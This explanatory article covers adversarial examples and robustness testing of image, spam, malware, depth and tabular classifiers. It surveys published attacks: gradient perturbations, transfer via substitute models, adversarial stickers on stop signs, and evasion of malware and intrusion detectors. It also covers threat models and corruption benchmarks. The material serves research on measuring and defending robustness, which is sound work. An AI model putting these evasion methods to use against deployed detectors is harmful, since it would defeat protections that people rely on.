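# Testing the robustness of neural networks with perturbed inputs and adversarial examples

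## What adversarial examples are and how they were discovered

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning system give a wrong answer, although the alteration should not change the right answer. In the best-known case, from 2013, researchers at Google, New York University and elsewhere altered photographs so faintly that a person could hardly see the difference, and an accurate image-recognition program then labelled the pictures "ostrich". The program was a neural network, a system whose behaviour depends on many adjustable values, called weights, that a training procedure had set using labelled examples. A robustness test measures how often a network's answer changes when its input is altered in ways that should not affect the right answer, and adversarial examples are the hardest cases such a test can contain.

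### What a classifier computes

A classifier takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. Inside the program an image is a list of numbers, one brightness value per pixel (three for a colour image), usually on a scale from 0 to 1. The network passes these numbers through layers of simple arithmetic and ends with one score per label. Researchers call these scores logits. A formula called softmax turns the logits z₁ … zₖ into positive numbers that add up to 1:

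pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If the logits are 5 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "iguana", softmax gives "cat" about 0.976 and the other two labels a combined 0.024. The network's answer is the label with the largest share. People read that share as the network's confidence, but answers with a confidence of 0.976 are not necessarily right 97.6% of the time.

The loss is a single number that measures how badly the output fits a given label. It is usually the negative logarithm of that label's share, so in this example the loss is about 0.02 if the picture shows a cat and about 4 if it shows a dog. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss on fixed examples. Someone looking for adversarial examples keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input instead, using the input gradient. This gradient lists how strongly each pixel would affect the loss if it became slightly brighter, and together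 these values give the direction in input space in which the loss rises fastest. OpenAI explains its use with a picture of an airplane. The attacker finds the direction that makes "cat" more probable, then moves the picture slightly in that direction.

The change to an input x is called a perturbation, written δ, so the network receives x + δ. A norm measures the perturbation's size, and the choice of norm matters more than it may seem. For example, we can compare two perturbations of a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers. The first brightens every pixel by 0.1, and the second turns eight black pixels white.

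| Norm | What it measures | Every pixel by 0.1 | Eight pixels by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | largest single change | 0.1 | 1 |
| ℓ2 | straight-line length | 2.8 | 2.83 |
| ℓ1 | summed absolute change | 78.4 | 8 |
| ℓ0 | number of values changed | 784 | 8 |

The two perturbations are almost the same size in the ℓ2 norm, but one looks like a faint haze and the other like scattered white dots. A tester therefore specifies both a norm and a budget ε, the largest perturbation allowed. Together, these usually define the perturbation set, which contains all the changes the test permits.

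Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under the worst perturbation in the set. A procedure that searches the set for an adversarial example is called an attack, even when the network's own developer runs it. In white-box testing, the attack has full access to the weights and so can compute gradients. In black-box testing, it has only the network's outputs, or not even those. Papers use "black box" for differing amounts of access, so Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, asks researchers to specify how much access they mean.

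Three collections of labelled images recur throughout this work. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, the size used above. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, each 32 by 32 pixels. The version of ImageNet that most tests use has much larger photographs and 1,000 labels. Some labels, such as "dhole" (an Asian wild dog), are obscure enough that people do badly on them too.

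### From spam filters to gradients

The first systematic studies were about email spam filters. A simple statistical filter gives each word a weight, positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail, and blocks a message if its weights add up to more than a threshold. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats filtering as a game against a spammer who knows all the weights. In the simplest version, the spammer loses one point for each added word and gains twenty for a delivered message, so the spammer can add up to twenty words without losing points overall. On a collection with 481 spam messages, the filter missed 94 before the spammer's changes and all 481 afterwards. A filter designed for exactly this spammer missed 93.

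Few spammers know a filter's weights, and Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning* (2005), called the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic. Their companion study, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how well spammers could do without it. An attacker with no access to the filter could get half of the blocked spam through by adding 150 words or fewer, chosen because they were common in ordinary English and rare in spam. An attacker who could send test messages needed only 30 words. The attacker first used the test messages to find one on the border between spam and legitimate mail, then added dictionary words to it one at a time to see which changed its label. Adding random dictionary words made mail look more like spam, probably because so many spammers were already padding their messages that way.

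All these filters were linear, meaning that they summed fixed weights, and for some years researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be harder to evade. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field by two of its participants, quotes a 2013 study of a detector for malicious PDF files. The most aggressive evasion the detector's designers could conceive had worked on 0.025% of the malicious files, and they attributed this low rate to the detector's nonlinearity. Biggio's group suspected that the rate was low because the attack was suited to linear classifiers. The gradient of a nonlinear classifier shows which features to change and in which direction, as the list of word weights does for a linear one.

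Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, built an attack on that idea. The classifier computes a number g(x), positive for malicious files and negative for legitimate ones. Starting from a malicious file x⁰, the attack searches for the x with the lowest g(x) within a distance d_max of x⁰. It takes a small step against the gradient of g, moves the point back to the edge of the permitted region if the step went too far, and repeats until the objective stops improving. An optional second term, called mimicry, pulls the file toward known legitimate ones.

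Their main test used PDF files, with counts of about 100 keywords as the features. The attack could only add keywords, because removing an object tends to corrupt the file. With the detectors set to raise false alarms on 0.5% of harmless files, a linear support vector machine (a classifier that places its boundary as far as it can from the examples on either side) missed almost every malicious file after five to ten additions. An attacker without the weights could do almost as well by training a substitute classifier on 100 files and attacking that. Neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade, at least partly because the search was weak. Their g was nearly flat away from the boundary, so the gradient gave the search almost no guidance, and adding the mimicry term was enough for it to make progress. Mistaking a weak search for a robust network has been a recurring problem in robustness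 testing since then.

### The smallest change that yields a chosen label

Christian Szegedy and his co-authors made the other discovery of 2013 without security in mind. By Biggio and Roli's account, the team wanted to see what deep networks had learned, so they looked for the smallest change to an image that would move it into another class. They expected the changes to appear in the background or in the structure of the object, but the changes were almost invisible. Goodfellow, one of the co-authors, proposed calling the altered images "adversarial examples".

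Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, posed the search as follows. Given an image x of m pixel values between 0 and 1, a classifier f and a wrong label l of the experimenter's choosing,

minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to f(x + δ) = l and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ.

The second condition merely ensures that the result is still an image. Solving this exactly is hard, so they solved an easier problem, minimising

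c·|δ| + loss(x + δ, l)

over valid images. The loss term pulls the image toward the label l, the other term charges for the size of the change, and c sets the price. They ran a standard gradient-based optimiser called L-BFGS at various values of c, looking for a small change that still produced the label. Because a network's loss surface has many dips, the result is an approximation, and a smaller successful change may exist. Later attacks take far fewer steps, in the fastest case just one.

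They applied the search to several small MNIST classifiers, to AlexNet, a well-known ImageNet network, and to a network of about a billion weights trained without labels on about ten million YouTube images. The search succeeded on every image they tried, for every network. The best-known demonstration shows photographs that AlexNet classified correctly beside altered copies, all of which it classified as "ostrich, Struthio camelus". The researchers chose the photographs at random and discarded none. The average distortion over 64 examples, measured as the square root of the average squared change per pixel value, was 0.0065. This is less than two steps of brightness on the 0-to-255 scale of ordinary image files.

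The MNIST results show that the size of a change alone does not explain the failures. When the researchers added Gaussian noise (independent random changes that follow a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1, equal to the full range from black to white, the digits became barely readable, but accuracy was still 51%. Adversarial changes with a distortion of about 0.06, roughly a sixteenth as large, reduced accuracy to 0%.

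Accuracy on ordinary digits did not protect a network either. A plain linear classifier with a test error of 7.4% misclassified every digit at an average distortion of 0.062. A network with two hidden layers of 200 units had a test error of 1.54%, but needed an average distortion of just 0.065. The worst classifier of the set, a linear one deliberately weakened during training, misread a fifth of the test digits yet needed the largest distortion, 0.14. Six small models are too few to establish a rule, but they show that a tester cannot infer robustness from clean accuracy.

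### Transfer between networks

Szegedy and colleagues tested whether each network's flaws were unique to it and arose by chance during training. They altered images to fool one network, then gave those images to the others. The percentages below are error rates on altered training images. "100-100-10" means two hidden layers of 100 units and ten outputs, and the autoencoder model is a classifier on top of a network that first learned to reconstruct its input.

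| Images altered against | Average distortion | Linear | 100-100-10 | 200-200-10 | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.062 | 100% | 2% | 3.9% | 2.7% |
| 100-100-10 | 0.058 | 28.9% | 100% | 6.6% | 2% |
| 200-200-10 | 0.065 | 38.2% | 20.3% | 100% | 2.7% |
| Autoencoder | 0.086 | 23.4% | 9.4% | 6.6% | 100% |
| None (Gaussian noise) | 0.1 | 5.0% | 0% | 0% | 0.8% |

The baseline for the linear classifier is 6.7%, the share of unaltered images it misread. The two networks with hidden layers misread none of the unaltered images, so the 20.3% in the third row is the clearest result. The smaller network misread that share of the images altered to fool the larger one, but none of the images with larger amounts of noise. In the other direction, the rate was only 6.6%. Researchers call this effect transfer, and it appears unevenly in this first table.

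All these networks had learned from the same images, so the flaws might still have come from that particular collection. To test this, the researchers split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two separate halves and trained a 100-100-10 network on each. Test images altered to fool the first network produced only 5.9% errors on the second, compared with 2.4% for noise of about the same size. When the researchers enlarged the same changes to a distortion of 0.1, the second network's error rate rose to 43%, while noise of that size produced 2.7%. The smallest change that fools the first network moves an image just past that network's boundary, so it may not cross the second network's boundary if that lies slightly further out. This would explain why a modest enlargement made such a difference.

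Transfer makes some black-box attacks possible. An attacker who cannot see inside the target network trains a substitute, creates adversarial examples for it and sends them to the target. Success depends partly on luck, but examples made to fool several substitutes at once are more likely to work. Goodfellow reproduces 2016 results from Liu and colleagues, who altered images to fool four of five ImageNet networks and tested them on the remaining one. Its accuracy on those images was between 0% and 6%. The changes were about ten times as large as those that made AlexNet classify photographs as ostriches.

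### Why accurate networks were expected to be stable

Goodfellow recalls that before about 2013 hardly anyone would have found a misclassified image interesting, because image classifiers made mistakes all the time. Such errors could be surprising only once networks had become accurate. People already debated whether a network could generalise to remote inputs, such as the same object from a new viewpoint. Szegedy and colleagues described, and overturned, the expectation that a network would at least generalise to images very close to one it classified correctly. It seemed safe to assume that, for some small enough radius around an image x, the network would give every x + δ within that radius the right label with high probability. Many older methods rely on this smoothness assumption, and it generally holds for human vision.

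Overfitting, the usual explanation, in which a model memorises its training examples and fails on new ones, did not account for the errors either, because these networks did well on new images. Cosma Shalizi, a statistician who presented the paper to a reading group at Carnegie Mellon in 2014, described the puzzle in his *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers* and offered an answer that made it less surprising. Test error is an average over the images that turn up. A classifier could be wrong at points arbitrarily close to every one of them without changing the average, if those points together had negligible probability. Szegedy and colleagues had suggested a similar picture, with rare "pockets" of error near virtually every image, but admitted that they did not know how common the pockets were. Researchers still disagree about why networks have them.

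### Sampling changes and searching for them

The pockets are the reason for two kinds of robustness test. An average-case test draws perturbations from a stated distribution, Gaussian noise for instance, and reports how often the network is right across the draws. A worst-case test counts an input as correct only if the network is right for every perturbation in the set, and so the tester has to search for the one that does the most harm. In symbols, with y the right label, D the distribution and S the perturbation set, the two tests ask of each input:

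average case: how probable is f(x + δ) = y when δ is drawn from D?

worst case: does f(x + δ) = y hold for all δ in S?

Random sampling can miss perturbations that a search would find. If one perturbation in a billion within the set changes the answer, a million random draws have about a one-in-a-thousand chance of including one, so the tester would almost certainly report a perfect score. A search that follows the input gradient may find one in a few dozen steps. The networks 100-100-10 and 200-200-10 would both have passed a noise test at 0.1 without an error, but both failed on every image when the researchers searched for changes of about 0.06.

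The appropriate test depends on where the changes to the input come from. An average describes the effects of camera noise well, because the noise is not aimed at a network's weak points. Someone trying to get past a malware detector searches for those weak points, and Goodfellow adds that such a person needs to succeed only once, since they can reuse an input that works.

A tester can also estimate the error in an average-case score. With 10,000 test images and one random draw for each, the standard error is at most half a percentage point, and more draws will reduce it. A worst-case search has no comparable margin of error. If it finds an adversarial example, that input is shown to be vulnerable, but if it finds none, either none exists or the search was too weak, as Biggio's plain gradient descent was against neural networks. The share of inputs that survive an attack is therefore only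 an upper estimate of robust accuracy, which a better attack could lower.

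## Specifying which changes to the input count

Nobody can test the claim that a network is "robust to small changes" without a definition of "small". If a critic produces an altered image that the network gets wrong, the developer can reply that the change was not small. A claim of robustness to every change is false, since anyone can paint over the whole picture. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) therefore ask developers to state a threat model, meaning the goals, knowledge and capabilities they assume an attacker has. They ask for this even where nobody expects an attack, because a worst-case test needs limits on the changes to the input, whatever causes them.

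The specification for a CIFAR-10 classifier can be short. The attacker starts from each of the 10,000 test images, knows the network's weights, may change each of an image's 3,072 values by at most 8/255, and succeeds if the network gives any wrong label. An image that meets these conditions is evidence of a failure that others can check.

### Goals, knowledge and capabilities

An attacker may want any wrong label or one in particular, as Szegedy and colleagues did when they altered photographs so that a network labeled them "ostrich". Most papers on neural networks call an attack with a chosen label "targeted". Biggio and Roli use the word for attacks on particular inputs, so a threat model should define it. Sometimes only one kind of error matters. The maker of a malware detector worries about malicious files that pass as harmless, and may not care whether someone can make a harmless file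 look malicious.

Biggio and Roli list four things an attacker may know: the training data, the features the system uses, the learning algorithm and the trained weights. A white-box attacker knows all four. A grey-box attacker typically knows the features and the kind of algorithm, and trains a substitute model on similar data. Biggio and Roli doubt that an attacker who knows nothing about the system can mount a useful attack. Someone trying to get a file past a malware detector must at least know whether it analyzes the program's code or its behavior when run, because adding code that never runs won't affect a detector that analyzes only behavior.

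Carlini and colleagues advise testers to assume that the attacker knows how a defence works, which is known in security as Kerckhoffs' principle. The developer may still keep a small secret, like a cryptographic key, if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. A fixed random vector added to every output would not qualify, because an attacker could recover it by subtraction.

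The attacker's capabilities define the perturbation set. Once a developer has stated that set, only a failure inside it can refute the developer's claim of robustness, though a failure outside it may be well worth knowing about.

### Norms and budgets

Most tests of image classifiers define the set with a norm:

S = { δ : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ }

As before, m is the number of values in the image, and the second condition keeps the image valid. The usual budgets are 8/255 in ℓ∞ for CIFAR-10, 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet, and 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10. A budget of 8/255 is eight steps on the 0-to-255 brightness scale, and some papers write it as ε = 8 and others as 0.031.

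A budget means little without its norm. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, and if all of them change by 8/255 the perturbation has an ℓ2 length of

√(3,072 × (8/255)²) = 55.4 × 0.0314 = 1.74.

This is about three and a half times the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Spread evenly over the image, a budget of 0.5 allows a change of only 2.3 steps per value.

| Usual test | Largest change to one value | Greatest ℓ2 length |
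|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 8 steps | 1.74 |
| ImageNet at 224 by 224 pixels, ℓ∞ budget 4/255 | 4 steps | 6.09 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 budget 0.5 | 127 steps | 0.5 |

Neither CIFAR-10 set contains the other. The ℓ2 set includes a change of half the brightness range to a single value, which is too large for the ℓ∞ set, and the ℓ∞ set includes faint changes to every value that are too long for the ℓ2 set. Knowing that a network withstands every ℓ∞ change up to 8/255 guarantees only that it withstands every ℓ2 change up to 0.031. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defence claimed to be robust to ℓ2 changes up to 1.5. An attack that changes values by up to 0.1 does not refute that claim, because such a change to a CIFAR-10 image can have an ℓ2 length of 5.5.

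### The dispute over small-norm changes

With norm-based sets, the tester doesn't have to label the altered inputs. If every image within ε of a picture of a cat is also a picture of a cat, a program can score a network's answers on thousands of altered images without asking a person what they show. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, recall that the researchers who introduced this measure meant it as a toy problem and hoped that its solution would carry over to other problems. By 2018, more than fifty papers on defences used much the same rules, in which the attacker receives a randomly chosen input and may change it by a small amount in some norm. Many of these papers cited security as their motivation.

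Gilmer and colleagues looked for real attackers who would have to follow such rules. They sorted attackers by what they can submit:

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input, changed so that nobody can see the difference | None found |
| A given input, changed visibly but with its content intact | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Any input that looks genuine | Wearing a disguise past face-recognition cameras while guards look on |
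| Any input that carries certain content | Spam, malware |
| Any input at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

People who watch a pirated boxing match will put up with a cropped picture, so the pirate has no reason to keep the change invisible. Papers on defences most often used the example of a stop sign subtly altered to fool a self-driving car. An attacker could instead knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Signs also fall over in the wind, so the car has to cope with a missing sign anyway.

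They also object that norms measure visibility badly. Shifting a picture by one pixel is hard to notice but makes a large difference in every norm. A bigger budget does not solve this, because it also admits images that have plainly changed. They showed this mismatch on MNIST, with a network that no one had managed to break within its ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. Changing only pixels more than two pixels away from the digit's strokes reduced the network's accuracy to 0% while leaving the digits perfectly readable. Drawing one straight line across the image at a random angle found an error in a median of six tries, with no access to the weights.

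Carlini and colleagues concede that norm-based threat models are "highly limited" and that passing a test based on them does not imply robustness to realistic attacks. They still defend these models, arguing that the allowed changes are defined precisely enough for real progress and that a network that fails against small-norm changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers too.

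That inference is sound when the set of realistic changes includes the small ones. For example, someone who can upload any image file can upload one with tiny changes to its pixels. The inference is weaker when the attacker cannot control individual pixels, as with a sign that a camera sees from a moving car. In that case it is a prediction that researchers have to test in experiments with real objects.

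### Rotations and shifts

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction and shifts of up to about a tenth of the image's width, or three pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Each change is defined by an angle, a horizontal shift and a vertical shift, so the researchers could try a grid of 31 × 5 × 5 = 775 combinations on every image. They counted an image as correct only if the network classified it correctly under all of them. Some of their networks had undergone adversarial training, which meant learning from adversarial examples made against their current weights, here within an ℓ∞ budget.

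| Data and training | Unaltered | One random change | Worst on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 99.3% | 94.2% | 26.0% |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ adversarial training | 98.7% | 88.0% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ adversarial training | 80.2% | 58.3% | 6.0% |
| ImageNet, standard | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% |

Training against ℓ∞ changes gave almost no protection on CIFAR-10, and on MNIST the network trained this way did far worse than the ordinary one. An ℓ∞ score would mislead anyone choosing between the two MNIST networks for a system that reads tilted digits.

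Rotating and shifting an image pushes part of it out of the frame, so the networks might have failed because that information was missing. Engstrom and colleagues checked this by placing the images on a larger black canvas, so that nothing was cut off, and training new networks on the padded images. The standard CIFAR-10 network was still only 6.6% accurate on the grid.

The set of allowed changes also affects which search method works. On the standard CIFAR-10 network, a search that followed the gradient for 200 steps left accuracy at 62.7%, while picking the worst of ten random changes lowered it to 20.1%. The loss rises and falls so often as an image turns that a gradient search stops at a nearby peak. With only three numbers to vary, a tester can search a fine grid instead, which is infeasible with 3,072 pixel values.

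### Patches and stickers

A patch attack changes one region of the image by any amount and leaves the rest alone. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, designed a sticker to make networks classify an image as "toaster" wherever the sticker appeared in it. They optimised it over many photographs, positions, sizes and angles so that it did not depend on a particular scene. The network VGG16 classified a photograph of a table with a banana as "banana" with 97% confidence. With the printed sticker beside the banana, it classified the scene as "toaster" with 99% confidence. Inserting a picture of a real toaster worked much less well. However, the sticker had been optimised with access to VGG16, and it fooled an unrelated phone app only when it filled a large part of the picture.

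Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers shaped to pass for graffiti on a real stop sign to make a classifier label it "Speed Limit 45". The classifier gave that label in photographs from all 15 combinations of distance and angle, with a confidence between 0.37 and 0.79. They then filmed the sign from a car travelling at up to 20 miles per hour and tested every tenth frame. The classifier gave the false label in 84.8% of these frames, whereas it read a clean sign correctly in every frame.

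These numbers are for a small classifier that the researchers built themselves. It distinguished 17 kinds of sign with 91% accuracy. The researchers cropped each image to the sign by hand before classifying it. With less careful, partly random cropping, the stickers produced the intended label about 70% of the time.

Cars on sale were harder to fool. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested published attacks, including the one by Eykholt and colleagues, on four car models from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States. The attacks used patches meant to stop the cars from detecting stop signs and speed-limit signs. The team designed the patches on public models because carmakers do not disclose their own. Of 30 combinations of attack, sign, public model and car, 28 had no effect. The success rate was 6.67%,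 compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. However, one function of one system failed every time.

Wang and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the car's memory. Once a car detects a sign, it typically keeps it in memory until it has driven past, so an attacker who wants to hide the sign must succeed at every moment when the car might detect it. An attacker who wants the car to detect a nonexistent sign needs to succeed only once. Suppose the car has ten chances to detect a real sign, and an attack hides it each time with a probability of 90%. If those chances were independent, the attack would hide the sign throughout only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of the time. Successive video frames are not independent, so the 35% is only an illustration, but it shows how a high failure rate for a classifier can become a low one for the car. A threat model for a vehicle should state whether it concerns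 failures of the classifier or of the whole car.

### Printed photographs

Printing and photographing an image blurs fine detail and shifts its colours, which might remove a faint perturbation. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) altered ImageNet pictures by up to 16/255, printed them on an office printer and photographed the pages with a phone. They used 102 random pictures for each attack and did nothing to help the changes survive this process.

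| Attack | Clean pictures, photographed | Altered pictures, digital | Altered pictures, photographed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large step away from the right label | 79.8% | 36.3% | 36.4% |
| Many small steps away from the right label | 72.9% | 28.4% | 49.0% |
| Many small steps toward the least likely label | 71.1% | 1.0% | 60.0% |

The percentages are the network's accuracy. With 102 pictures, their standard error is about five points, much smaller than the differences between the attacks. The attack that did the most damage to digital files did the least after printing. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that the small steps produce subtler changes, which depend on exact pixel values and are easier to destroy.

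*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) follows the same procedure with newer equipment. None of the ordinary attacks worked after printing, not even the one-step attack that had survived it in 2016. The researchers then computed the attack's loss from the network's output on the photographed print. This reduced accuracy to zero in many cases, with changes no larger than before, although the same images worked poorly as digital files.

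So the evidence supports the prediction by Carlini and colleagues fairly well for printed images, provided that the attacker accounts for how printing changes the image. The prediction has less support on the road, where the attackers had no access to the network and a classifier's error could cause harm only if it changed how the vehicle behaved.

### Distances and tables

Some networks estimate a quantity instead of choosing a label. A stereo system takes pictures from two cameras side by side, finds the same point in both pictures, and measures how far it has shifted between them. Nearby objects shift more. Suppose that for one pair of cameras the distance in metres is 120 divided by the shift in pixels, so a surface 6 metres away shifts by 20 pixels. If the surface has stripes that repeat every 4 pixels, shifts of 16 and 24 pixels, which correspond to distances of 7.5 and 5 metres, make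 the stripes line up just as well.

*Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (University of Florida, 2026) reports that a team led by Sara Rampazzi found that repeating patterns could mislead every kind of stereo system it tested, including both conventional algorithms and AI models. When the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, part of it appeared close enough to trigger automatic braking in the vehicle behind. A striped fence can have the same effect without an attacker. But repetition alone does not always cause a large error. In *DepthVanish* (2025), a patch with a simple repeated pattern led to an estimate of 7.1 metres for a true distance of 7 metres. A tester therefore has to specify the spacing, size and position of the stripes, and how large an error in metres counts as a wrong answer.

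Tabular data raise a different difficulty, because many small changes to a row of numbers produce a record that could not exist. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) tested a classifier that detects intrusions from four properties of network traffic. The classifier was built from decision trees, not a neural network, but the question of which changes to allow is the same. An attack that used only the classifier's outputs and could alter the numbers freely changed the classification of 81.8% of 1,000 records. Most of the altered records were invalid. For instance, the state of a connection is encoded as a row of zeros with a single 1, but the attack wrote values as high as 247,739 into it. When the researchers forced the altered records back into a valid format, the success rate fell to 42.9%.

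They also devised a score that discounts changes according to how unrealistic they are, which reduces the 81.8% to 0.12%. The low score does not show that the classifier is robust, because an attack suited to tables changed its answer for 89.2% of the records while keeping them valid. On the researchers' scale of 0 to 100, the classifier's worst-case robustness was 73 against attacks that ignored the format and 13 against those that respected it. Even the stricter rules cover only the format of a record, so they do not establish that traffic with a different protocol or connection state would still carry out the same intrusion.

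### Checking that the right answer stays the same

Testers who use any perturbation set assume that its changes don't alter the correct answer, but they seldom check this. With malware, they can run the altered file and see whether it still does its damage. With images, they have to ask people, and the result depends heavily on the question they ask.

One could ask whether people can tell that an image has been altered. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), which studies attacks on models that handle both images and text, participants labeled 25 altered and 25 unaltered images as "perturbed" or "clean". They caught 42% of the altered images at a budget of 16/255 and 27.4% at 8/255, and they mislabeled more of the clean images at 8/255. This measures how visible a change is, but not whether it affects what people recognize in the image.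 A person can notice a grainy texture and still see a cat, or miss the alteration and see something else.

Adversarial changes would be more worrying if they affected what people see. Carlini and colleagues mention a 2018 study by Elsayed and colleagues in which people with limited viewing time appeared vulnerable to some adversarial examples. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) found that perturbations made to fool networks also biased people's choices in the same direction. This bias does not mean that the correct label has changed. An image of an elephant altered to make a network answer "clock" might seem very slightly more clock-like to people than another image of an elephant does, but "elephant" would still be the right answer.

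Researchers disagree about how closely people's perception of such images matches the labels networks give them. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people reliably anticipated the machine's label for pictures ranging from television static to photographs of objects. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* attributes most of this agreement to educated guesses. Participants had only a few labels to choose from, and could often pick the machine's answer from a superficial feature such as colour. Once the researchers controlled for the choice of images, labels and attack, agreement dropped to near chance. The two results are compatible if people are good at guessing how a machine would label a picture without seeing it that way themselves, and for a tester only what people see is relevant.

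The usual budget of 8/255 may be too large for some images. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that attacks within this budget that fooled a classifier combining several resolutions of an image "not infrequently" changed what people saw as well. In one case, a house came to look like a road. The evidence is informal, since it includes the responses of a lecture audience that chose from a short list of labels, which is known to inflate agreement. If this finding holds up, some of the "errors" in a standard test are cases in which a person would give the same new answer as the network, and a perfect score would require the network to keep the original label after people had stopped seeing the original object.

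A fairly easy way to check whether the perturbation budget is too large is to have people label images altered by the attack, mixed with unaltered ones. Randomly chosen changes within the budget are not an adequate substitute, because the attack selects the rare changes most likely to make an image resemble another class. Participants should have plenty of time and the full list of labels, and should not know the network's answer. If they mislabel the altered images more often than the unaltered ones, the budget is too large for that data.

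## Measuring accuracy under noise and common corruptions

Rain on a lens, camera shake and heavy file compression all alter images without anyone intending harm. An average-case test for such conditions applies transformations that should not change the correct label. The tester applies each one at several strengths to the same labelled images, then reports accuracy for every type and strength alongside accuracy on the clean images. The strengths should range from barely noticeable to severe, because two networks that are equally accurate in light fog may differ widely in thick fog.

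### Testing without knowing the right output

Software engineers use a similar method, called metamorphic testing, when they don't know a program's correct output. A tester may not know sin(1.3) to twelve decimal places, but does know that sin(x) = sin(π − x). If a program that computes sines gives clearly different values for 1.3 and π − 1.3, at least one is wrong. The sine example comes from *DeepEvolution* (2019), which applies metamorphic testing to neural networks. The method is older than that paper. *Test Adequacy for Metamorphic Testing* (2024) cites a 1998 technical report from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, as well as DeepTest, a later tool for testing self-driving cars.

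A tester can check whether an image classifier f gives the same output for an image x and an altered copy T(x), so that f(T(x)) = f(x), where T is a transformation such as blurring. This check needs no labels, so the tester can use hours of unlabelled video from the system's own camera, but a network that outputs "cat" for every image would pass. If the images are labelled, the tester can also measure accuracy on the altered copies, because the original labels still apply.

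Individual answers are worth recording along with accuracy, because accuracy can hide changes in them. Suppose a network classifies 80 of 100 clean pictures correctly. After blurring, it gets ten of those wrong but eight of the other twenty right. Accuracy falls by only two points, although at least 18 answers have changed. In *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore sort each picture into one of five outcomes: right both times, right then wrong, wrong then right, the same wrong answer twice, or two different wrong answers.

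In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models that answer questions about images and found that mild corruption sometimes improved accuracy through unstable switches from wrong to right answers. They selected pictures on which corruption affected the models' predictions, so their result can't be used to estimate how common such improvements are.

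### ImageNet-C and the mean corruption error

ImageNet-C is the standard test of image classifiers' accuracy under common corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built it by applying 15 types of corruption to ImageNet's validation images.

| Category | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise (from the discrete nature of light), impulse noise (scattered wrong pixels) |
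| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Each of the 15 corruption types comes at five severities, which makes 75 altered versions of every image. Even at the same severity, the corruption varies between images where possible. For example, each image gets a different fog pattern.

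Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a network's errors by those of AlexNet, the 2012 network. If E(s, c) is the share of pictures a network gets wrong at severity s of corruption c, its corruption error is

CE(c) = Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s, c)

with both sums over the five severities. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 values of CE, usually written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. The figures below are invented, to show the calculation for one corruption.

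| | Clean error | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New network | 24% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 300 |
| AlexNet | 44% | 58% | 68% | 78% | 86% | 90% | 380 |

The new network's corruption error is 300 / 380 = 79%. It makes fewer errors than AlexNet at every severity, but it also makes far fewer on clean images. To measure only the increase in error due to corruption, Hendrycks and Dietterich subtract each network's clean error from its error at each severity before taking the ratio. This gives (300 − 5 × 24) / (380 − 5 × 44) = 180 / 160 = 112.5%, so corruption reduced the new network's accuracy more than AlexNet's. Their relative mCE is the average of this ratio over the 15 corruption types.

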